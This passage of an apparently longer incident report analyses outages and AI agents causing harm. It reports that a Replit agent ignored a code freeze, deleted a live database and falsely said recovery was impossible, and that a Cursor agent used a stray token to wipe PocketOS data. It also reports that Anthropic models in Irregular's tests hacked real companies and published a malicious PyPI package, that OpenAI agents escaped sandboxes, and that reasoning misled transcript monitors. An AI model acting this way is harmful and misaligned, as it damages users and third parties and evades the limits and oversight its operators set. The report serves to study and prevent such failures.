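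The fourth safeguard is an independent check of the installed software. A second person or a separate program inspects each machine and compares what is installed with the plan. At Knight, this would have exposed the missing update if the checker had inspected all eight servers and had not relied on the technician's record of the work.

The same check would not have helped CrowdStrike, because the affected machines had exactly the file that the company meant to send. CrowdStrike needed to compare the template's definition with the sensor's code. Once its engineers knew what to look for, they wrote a program to do this on the day of the outage and put it into use eight days later. The program also confirmed that no other template had the same mismatch.

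### How often changes and operators cause outages

Two famous failures cannot show how common such errors are. Oppenheimer and colleagues studied three large, unnamed internet services. They analysed 138 failures that users could have noticed: 61 at an online portal, 56 at a content-hosting company and 21 at a service whose users mostly read data. For each failure, they looked for the first component that had failed, counting operators as a component.

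Oppenheimer and colleagues found that operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of the three services. At the third, network problems caused 76 percent of failures. In all three, more than half of the operator errors that led to a failure were configuration errors, and most happened during normal maintenance rather than emergency repairs. Operator errors also often took longer to fix than other kinds.

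At the two services with data on smaller faults, however, hardware and software problems were more common than operator errors. These services had spare equipment that took over when a machine broke, but an operator often changed files that affected a whole service, so a spare machine did not help.

The study is old, covers only three companies, and excludes security incidents. But the researchers read operators' written accounts of individual failures instead of relying on the database fields, which operators had often filled in incorrectly, contradicting their own accounts.

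Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on a much larger sample, thousands of post-mortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37 percent of outages, configuration changes 31 percent, and hardware 2 percent. A trigger is the event that sets off an outage and may not be the underlying weakness, which Google counts separately. Software was the underlying weakness in 41 percent of outages, and failures in the development process were in 20 percent. In CrowdStrike's case, a configuration update triggered the outage, but the mismatch had been in the software for months.

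Google's figures cover only outages at one company that its staff chose to write up. They also do not show how risky a single change is, because they leave out the changes that caused no trouble. When operators change a system many times a day, recent changes will cause many of its outages even if each change is fairly safe.

*Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives a more recent but weaker estimate. Bunschoten collected 979 of Google's public incident reports and kept the 258 that mentioned a root cause. He labelled 50 by hand and used a language model to label the rest. Of the 258 incidents, 44 (17 percent) were labelled as configuration errors, and 56 were too unclear to classify. The share is lower than Google's 31 percent, but this does not show that configuration errors have become rarer, because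 Bunschoten classified root causes while Google counted triggers, and a company may publish reports on only some of its failures.

Oppenheimer and colleagues also looked at what might have prevented or reduced 40 of the portal's failures, and judged that more testing on the live service would have helped in 26 cases, better detection and reporting of faults in more than 10, and extra spare equipment in 9. They made these judgements in hindsight, and the portal already used some of these methods. They favoured live tests partly because companies tended to set up test systems slightly differently from the real ones. The separate equipment built for NORAD and proposed for Hawaii has the same drawback.

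All three studies start from recorded failures, so they are likely to miss configuration errors that have not yet caused trouble. Oppenheimer and colleagues came across one such error by chance. A configuration problem had stopped the hosting company's backups to tape for a year and a half, but staff gave it low priority because a second machine held a copy of the data. One night the main disk failed, and before anyone noticed, an operator wiped and reinstalled the second machine, so the company lost the database in which it recorded its failures.

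## Coding agents with access to live systems: Replit and Amazon, 2025

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and runs commands for a person. If a developer connects one to a live system, it can do as much damage as a human operator. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database that its user had told it to leave alone. In December, Amazon's cloud business had a service interruption. The Financial Times later linked it to an internal coding agent, while Amazon blamed access settings.

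### A freeze written in a text file

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit and posting about his progress on X. Replit's agent writes software from plain-language requests, a practice known as vibe coding. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his early enthusiasm, which continued despite $607.70 in extra charges for three and a half days of work.

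By 18 July Lemkin was complaining that the agent kept ignoring code freezes, periods in which nobody may change the software. He had declared his freeze in words. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent's instruction file, replit.md, prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. SaaStr adds that he repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, although in The Register's report the eleven warnings seem to concern records that the agent had invented.

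During the freeze the agent ran "npm run db:push", which developers commonly use to make a database's structure match their code. The command wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This is weak evidence of what led to the command, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, and made a false statement about recovery in the same exchange. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave better evidence in a reply of 20 July, which appears in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). He confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the live database and said this should never have been possible.

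At that time, Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app. The agent needed write access to that database for its ordinary work, so it could also change the live data, and the freeze did not remove that access. SaaStr accepts some of the blame because its staff had never considered that the preview and live databases might be the same. They were wrong about a boundary that another company had built, as Anthropic was about Irregular's network.

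Enforcing the freeze would have required removing the agent's ability to change the code and the database, which SaaStr says Replit's design made "simply impossible". On 20 July, after the deletion, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. The deletion would probably count as a control incident under the definition that US agencies adopted in 2026, because the agent did something its operator had explicitly forbidden.

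The agent also told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, because rollback did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. He tried a rollback anyway, within about a day, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide already described rollback as reversing database changes. According to TechTarget, Masad attributed the error to the agent's lack of access to the proper internal documents. Lemkin called the false statement a lie, but a guess by a model without the right documents would have looked the same to him. Either way, he could have lost recoverable data if he had believed the agent. The stakes were modest compared with those for a working business, because the app was a demonstration, as Lemkin told his followers, though it held real data.

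### Separate databases

Over that weekend Replit began giving each app separate development and live databases. Masad also promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code, and said the agent would have to search Replit's documentation. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised a written review of the failure.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but cannot modify the live one, which it reads through a read-only copy. This restriction holds even if the agent misreads a request or ignores an order.

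Changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags any change that could remove data, lets the user try it on a copy, and applies it only after the user approves. An agent's mistake can still destroy live data if the user approves it without reading carefully. For example, when someone renames a column, Replit asks whether the change is a rename, and it drops the column's data if the user does not confirm that it is.

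The new arrangement also took time to cover older apps. Under Replit's earlier system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss. Users can also connect an app to a database that Replit does not manage, which a rule about Replit's own live database would not necessarily protect.

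SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. The mode does enforce one if it leaves the agent with no tools for making changes, but only until the user switches back.

### Amazon and the Financial Times

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other organisations. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers had let an internal coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. According to The Decoder's summary, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. The day after the Financial Times report, Amazon published a reply saying the newspaper had got the cause wrong.

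| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A system used by customers, in parts of mainland China | One service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes without intervening | A misconfigured role, which could happen with any tool or by hand |
| Other events | A second incident, involving the agent Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |
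| Evidence | Four people familiar with the matter, and other employees, all unnamed | The company's own statement |

Outsiders can verify little of either side's account. AWS never published its internal report on the interruption, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The newspaper's sources were well placed to know, but they may have had their own views about the company's use of AI. Amazon knows the most about what happened, but it has a commercial interest because it sells the tool blamed for the interruption.

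The two accounts of the December event contradict each other less than their wording suggests. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* explains that Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. The misconfigured role (in cloud computing, a set of permissions that a person or program can use) would then have allowed the deletion, and Kiro's choice of method would explain why it happened. Amazon's statement does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment.

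As Amazon says, an engineer or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage. The agent may still have mattered, because an experienced engineer might have looked for a smaller repair before deleting a live environment. Nobody outside Amazon can judge how likely that was without the internal report. One of the newspaper's sources, a senior AWS employee, called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

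Amazon's diagnosis is the more useful of the two for preventing a repeat, because a role with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whether a person or an AI agent attempted it. The company said it had added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The review gives a second person a chance to catch an engineer's mistake before it reaches the live system, a check that Knight Capital lacked.

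A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents prepared for a meeting had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that it was caused by a user error that the company's systems allowed to spread further than it should have. The reference may have been deleted because it was wrong, or to play down AI's actual role.

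### The PocketOS deletion

A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the company that hosted its data published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

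The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It needed a token, a string of characters that proves a request comes from an authorised account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Within nine seconds, the agent's single request had deleted the live database and the backups that Crane could see.

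Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's API treated it like any other request. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab says that some tokens are limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. By his account, Crane could have created a token with full access without knowing that he had a choice.

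Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, wrote that deleting a volume deleted its backups too, which left him with a copy three months old. Abdelwahab says that the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane could neither see nor restore any such backup that Saturday, when rental businesses had customers arriving to collect cars, and he was rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Crane wrote his post before anyone had recovered the data, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* later reported that both sides said it had been restored.

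Crane's title refers to a text in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. Lemkin's screenshots warrant caution for the same reason. Railway confirmed the token, the command and the missing delay, so those details do not depend on the agent's text.

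There are other reports of such deletions, but the evidence for them is weaker. Vanlightly mentions that Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files a few days after Lemkin's loss. These cases can't be used to estimate how often coding agents destroy data, because people rarely publish accounts of agents that obeyed their instructions.

### From a borrowed credential to a lost database

The losses began with the credentials the agents could use. A service generally checks whether a token or password is valid and what it permits, but it cannot distinguish a person from an agent using it. Kiro reportedly worked with its operator's permissions, and Replit's agent had a direct connection to Lemkin's live data. The PocketOS agent took its token from a file. Crane had never meant to give it that access, but any program that can read a developer's files can use the keys stored in them. Keeping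 track of what a credential can access is even harder when many people or programs share it, as they did with one in OpenAI's research environment in 2026.

An approval step might stop the agent before it uses the credential. Amazon normally required two people to approve Kiro's changes, but the engineers reportedly let it work without intervening. Lemkin's approval step existed only in the instructions, so it depended on the agent stopping to ask. An agent may also treat a request to fix a problem as permission to run any command that might help, when the developer meant only one small repair. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. That would help only if the message named what the agent was about to delete. Hawaii's confirmation prompt left out that kind of detail.

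The destructive command in these cases is usually valid. Developers update database structures, rebuild environments and delete storage volumes in their normal work, so an operator cannot ban these commands everywhere. A deletion that is routine in staging may be disastrous on the live system. Abdelwahab observes that a person knows this difference even when the interface treats both systems alike, whereas an agent may misunderstand it or be unaware of it. He also thinks agents are more likely than people to continue after an error and make it worse.

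Whether the command causes a lasting loss depends on the backups. If the same credential can delete both the data and its backups, one wrong command can remove both. Replit's earlier versions survived, so Lemkin only needed to find out that they existed. At PocketOS, deleting the volume also deleted the backups listed under it. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and has also delayed the deletion of backups. These delays give anyone monitoring the system time to notice and reverse an agent's mistake, though they do not prevent it.

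Instructions may still make each of these steps less likely, and they can cover requests that permissions cannot, such as keeping the code simple. But an operator who has only told an agent not to delete a database has not limited the damage it can do, because the model may not follow the instruction. Crane describes such prompts as "advisory, not enforcing". The rule in replit.md and the rules in Cursor's prompt both failed because nothing enforced them.

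### One task, three credentials

Suppose a car rental company backs up its live database every midnight. The database holds 10,000 bookings, and a bug has given 200 of them the wrong price. The company asks a coding agent to correct the prices. Partway through, the agent wrongly concludes that the bookings table is damaged and issues a command to delete and rebuild it.

| Credential | How the 200 prices get corrected | Effect of the delete command | Worst result of a wrong command |
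|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The agent finds the errors and writes a correction, which an employee checks and runs | The database refuses it | None, unless the employee runs a faulty correction |
| Scoped: read bookings, change prices | The agent corrects them itself | The database refuses it | 10,000 wrong prices |
| Administrator's | The agent corrects them itself | The table disappears | The company loses all 10,000 bookings and their backups |

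The company can finish the job with any of the three. The read-only credential requires an employee to spend time checking, and the protection depends on how well they check. It also leaves the customers' details exposed, since an agent that can read them may be able to copy them elsewhere.

The scoped credential saves that time and prevents the deletion, but a faulty correction could still corrupt 50 times as many prices as the bug did. The company could reduce this risk by blocking any command that changes more than, say, 250 bookings. To repair the damage, it would copy the old prices from the midnight backup and work out by hand the prices of any bookings made since then.

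With the administrator's credential, the agent can delete the backups too, which would leave the company with nothing to restore. Even if it leaves them alone, the company loses the bookings made since midnight. The task did not require this extra access, and the only advantage of granting it was that nobody had to work out which permissions the agent needed.

A scoped credential has to limit what it can be used to do, as well as where. The narrower Railway tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, to a workspace, a project or an environment. Crane needed his token to manage web addresses for his services. If those services were in the same environment as the live database, even a token confined to that environment might have been able to delete the database. Crane's complaint that he could not restrict a token to one kind of operation still has force, although he was wrong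 that Railway offered no narrower tokens.

The company must also search the agent's environment for stored keys before the work starts, so that the agent cannot find a stronger credential than the one it was issued. An agent with a read-only credential gains an administrator's access if it reads a file on the same machine that contains an administrator's token. Railway recommends a connection for agents that avoids keeping keys on the machine. The user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent may reach, and receives access that expires after a short time.

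## Tests wrongly left connected to the internet: Irregular's evaluations, 2026

SaaStr's staff had misunderstood a boundary that Replit built, and in 2026 several AI developers made a similar error with Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well new models can hack. Bloomberg reported in November that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Anthropic's account is the most detailed, so Anthropic is the main source on why its own models attacked strangers' systems.

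### How the companies divided the work

Irregular has about 45 employees, and its tests last days or weeks, according to Vanguardia's *¿Cómo se prueban de forma segura los modelos de IA ‘sobrehumanos’?*. In a typical test, Irregular instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack. It tells the model that it is in a safe environment, often one with no internet connection, and that it should do whatever it must to reach its goal. Some tasks are impossible, and Irregular grades the model on the techniques it tries.

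Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular supplied the network, so each company depended on the other for containment. Anthropic stated that the model had no internet access, but this was false because Irregular had left the network connected. Instructions about where the model should stop could only come from the prompt, which did not include any.

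Anthropic uses outside testers because they provide an independent assessment and more varied exercises than it could build alone. In the spring of 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, the kind of fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

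OpenAI had described a smaller case in its September 2024 system card for o1. After the intended target failed to start, the model used a misconfigured test host to get the flag.

### Four incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents, found by reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how models behave once online, because Anthropic has not said in how many of those runs the network was actually open. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and a seventh run.

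Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. Irregular had given the company almost the same name as a real business with a live website. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the practice target without finding the name, then came across the real business and attacked that instead. It downloaded users' records, read chat histories and deleted an account. Three other runs attacked the same business. In July Anthropic called this the most serious harm it had found.

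Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet by about its 30th action. A document in the exercise described a software package that the fictional company would install, and the model published a malicious version on the real PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a malicious package was the intended solution to the exercise but finds it plausible.

The model spent most of the run trying to get the accounts it needed, and published the package around its 1,400th action. The package was available for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

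The third model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through because the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet and ran experiments to find out whether that internet was real. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a real company's system.

The fourth incident, in January, was the earliest. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer finish the task and tried to abort. The abort command failed because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it entered a third party's machine, changed that machine's settings and read one person's private information. A working abort command would probably have ended the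 run before the model reached anyone, so this incident involved an error by Anthropic as well as the open network.

The models differed in how they explained their targets and in whether they stopped.

| Model | What its reasoning stated | Evidence against it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The business was real but part of the exercise | Nobody had authorised an attack on a real business | It attacked until the site stopped responding |
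| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Genuine security certificates, checks against bots at sign-up, outside systems installing the package | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica, and nearby machines were other competitors' targets | Genuine certificates and, later, the name of a real company | It recognised the company and stopped |
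| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | They had no known link to its target, as the model itself briefly noted | It used up its allowance of text |

### The effect of a false prompt

All four prompts contained the same false statement, but the models drew different conclusions from it. Mythos 5 and the research model dismissed real systems as simulated. Opus 4.7 described the business as real, and the early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation. Those two treated any system they could reach as a permitted target, and the false statement probably mattered less for them than the lack of an instruction to the contrary.

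Anthropic tested this by rerunning the models from chosen points in their transcripts after editing what they had seen. Extra evidence that Opus 4.7's target was an established business made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the target from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and in most of those the model only read data. A message from the operator prohibiting access cut the share to zero.

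Mythos 5 is a harder case. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It decided the internet was not real because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates and because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was right. Anthropic said in July that the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones, since Anthropic itself had told them in the prompt that they were offline.

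By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this explanation. It had shown the outputs from the run one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. But the copies did not see the earlier context, including the false statement, so the prompt could account for part of the gap.

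Anthropic obtained stronger evidence by restarting Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan and adding signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. The model changed its behaviour only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet. It then never continued by the same route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

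The false statement may therefore have affected how Mythos 5 described its situation more than how it acted. The statement also matched the model's experience, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. The company suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

Unlike NORAD's officers, who could telephone another command post when a display looked wrong, the models had no one to ask, and at least two of them had no working way to end the task. Anthropic reran the research model with a command that let it end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model used the command in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. Without that option, its decision to stop was partly luck, since it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns that started from the moment it recognised the real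 company.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic saw signs of internet access the same day it began the review and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified the first three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report three days later.

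Despite the quick halt, the incidents were detected late. The earliest of the three dated from April, and Anthropic looked for them only after another company's disclosure. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, but PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package without any warning from Anthropic or Irregular.

Anthropic waited three days after identifying the incidents before it told Irregular. Anthropic's own tests had already stopped, but Irregular had other clients. Any developer running tests on a similarly configured network that weekend would have had no warning.

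The first search was also incomplete. To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of tests that had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while gathering material for an outside review, and then found the January incident, about seven months after it happened.

Anthropic next searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It is somewhat reassuring that the search recovered all the known cases, but it depended on a model to recognise other models' misconduct and could have missed a case unlike any of the four.

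### Anthropic's explanation changes

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is the usual approach to a contractor's error in a blameless post-mortem. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself.

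On 31 August Anthropic blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour. By 9 September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: their reasoning was biased, and they pursued a narrow task recklessly. It regretted using what the models had written to make strong claims about what they believed. The 5.5 percent result also weakened the encouraging interpretation of the research model's decision to stop.

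The later explanation is more credible, partly because it rests on experiments and partly because it is worse for Anthropic, which sells the models. But it does not clear the operators, since Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes the incidents would not have happened on an isolated network. The misalignment helps to explain why the models attacked strangers once the open network let them do so.

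Anthropic traced part of Mythos 5's behaviour to one of its own training decisions. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle. Staff worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic released that version, although it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake and thinks it probably made the model worse. In Reason's terms, the decision created a latent condition, which did no harm outside the company until the model ran on an open network.

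Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, and the parties can extend it. METR did not appear to have published its findings by early November, eight weeks after the September announcement.

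Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed an internal Anthropic report under terms that let the company veto publication. A METR report of 5 November measured how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. That report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

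### The missing checks

In July Anthropic named several checks that might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The two companies could have validated every route to the internet before the tests, monitored the logs live and reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic added that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had stated that they did have internet access.

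Testing every route to the internet takes more than one trial connection. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the machine that ran the model's commands was directly connected to the internet, so a trial request from it would have revealed the error. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 reached the internet through practice targets with their own connections. In those runs, a tester who checked only the machine running the model's commands could have concluded that the network was closed.

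Anyone monitoring the runs live would have had plenty of time to intervene. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took well over a thousand actions on the internet before it published anything.

On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had resumed external tests under new rules. It had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these rules, which Anthropic also follows. By default, such tests run in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's own interface, and the tester verifies the setup before each evaluation. The model must first try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision. Testers must also run live monitoring that ends the test if the model goes beyond its permitted limits.

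Testers must also confirm that the exercise has a solution. This rule fits the incidents well, since two of the models had lost their targets and another had failed for about 1,800 actions before it looked elsewhere. But the early Opus 4.6 lost its target during the run, so it needed a working way to exit the run, and a check beforehand would not have helped.

Anthropic also now wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the network open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat what it finds as simulated.

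Prompts must now also state which systems and actions are in scope. In July Anthropic thought such a statement would probably have kept its models off the internet, but its later experiments make this less certain. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came right before the model's next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. In a real test, the opening prompt may come more than a thousand turns before a given action.

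Anthropic also built simulated exercises that stated a scope but could be solved only by going outside it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. An automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in an ordinary exercise. Even so, a written scope is not enough to contain these models.

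Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also repeat its mistakes about its surroundings. When Anthropic replayed the incidents to its new blocking monitors, they reliably caught the behaviour. But another monitor, which reads transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

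### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Press reports give much less detail about the other developers' incidents. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an article hostile to Irregular, says that OpenAI described models gaining unauthorised access to web systems in a disclosure on 4 August. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two weeks earlier. Effort dates reports of a statement from Meta to 6 August. Vanguardia reports that Meta said its models had done something similar to Anthropic's.

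Bloomberg lists Google among the companies that disclosed incidents but gives no details of Google's case. Articles from August and mid-September named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so Google's disclosure probably came later.

*This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), from the conservative American outlet Blaze Media, says that in the OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic cases alike, the internet was available when it should not have been and the models generally believed that the real computers were part of the exercise. The first point matches Irregular's own admission. The second needs caution because Anthropic has since withdrawn its strongest claims about what its models believed.

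Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent opinion. But when several developers hire the same contractor, one weakness in its procedures can affect them all, much as one faulty CrowdStrike file crashed computers at many companies. Bloomberg attributes the escapes to Irregular's "errors", so it is unclear whether one wrong setting or several caused them.

### Irregular's explanation

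Irregular published a post-mortem on 14 August. According to Blaze Media, it explained what had gone wrong and what the company had done about it, but did not give the total number of times a model had attacked a real system. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the post-mortem heavy on "marketing spin". He accused Irregular of using ambiguous language that made several compromises sound like one.

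At a conference in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Bloomberg quotes him as saying that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended for the specific tests" because of a misunderstanding that resulted from an error. He said the fault lay in the configuration and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. He had earlier acknowledged Irregular's error but added that the models made matters worse by behaving in shocking and unexpected ways. The two statements are compatible, since a model can behave badly on the internet without having bypassed safeguards to reach it.

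Anthropic did not mention time pressure in its explanations. It is a plausible cause, since developers want test results before they release a model, but Lahav is not reported to have said whose deadlines were involved. If the clients set them, a rule requiring the contractor to verify isolation before every test would also need a schedule that allowed time for it.

Lahav called the repair "actually very straightforward" and said Irregular had finished it on the same day. But at least one of Anthropic's tests had been connected to the internet in January, and neither company noticed until July.

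His account also leaves open what kind of error it was. An engineer may have known that the machines should be offline but missed a setting, which would be a slip or a lapse. A colleague could then have caught it by comparing the network with the plan. Or Irregular may have misunderstood what Anthropic wanted and built the network as planned. The same comparison would then have found nothing wrong, just as CrowdStrike's validator passed rules that matched a faulty definition. To catch the misunderstanding, the companies would have needed to compare Anthropic's prompt with Irregular's network.

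Neither company has explained publicly which settings were wrong, who was responsible for checking them or what they misunderstood about each other's roles. Bloomberg reported in November that Lahav had disclosed few technical details, and that an 11,000-word post he published in August dealt mainly with the future of AI security. Irregular has not given a total, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's seven runs make up most of the attacks in its tests or a small part of them.

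## Missed warnings before a break-in: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

Unlike Irregular, OpenAI had closed its network, but in July 2026 its agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. By then OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times. In May an internal team saw agents going online without permission, in June on-call staff traced an alert to misbehaving agents, and in early July responders found that agents had taken over a shared service.

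Most of the evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It dates many events to the minute but rarely explains staff's decisions. OpenAI also had legal reasons to word the report carefully. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week.

### The intended boundary

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block such work in its public products. Each run had its own sandbox, with a command line and the tools its task required. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another.

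Many tasks need software packages, so OpenAI gave the agents access to JFrog's package service, Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted in its research environment. The sandboxes could then install software without contacting public package stores, which reduced outside traffic and made installation more reliable. Many research workloads shared a credential for the service. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache that enforced central rules.

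In Lampson's terms, the shared package service was neither trustworthy nor properly confined. Agents in separate sandboxes could leave notes for one another on it, and it could reach outside systems that the sandboxes could not. The agents found flaws in the service and got out to the internet through it.

The sandbox itself had received more attention. The Stack reports that on 1 July an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a public talk on protecting machines from agents that might try to take control of them "in an overzealous fashion". He recommended microVMs, a small kind of virtual machine. On 9 July two agents took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. When one of them tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network rules blocked it. The agent got out only through the package service, an exception that OpenAI had made on purpose.

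### From a stray file to a message board

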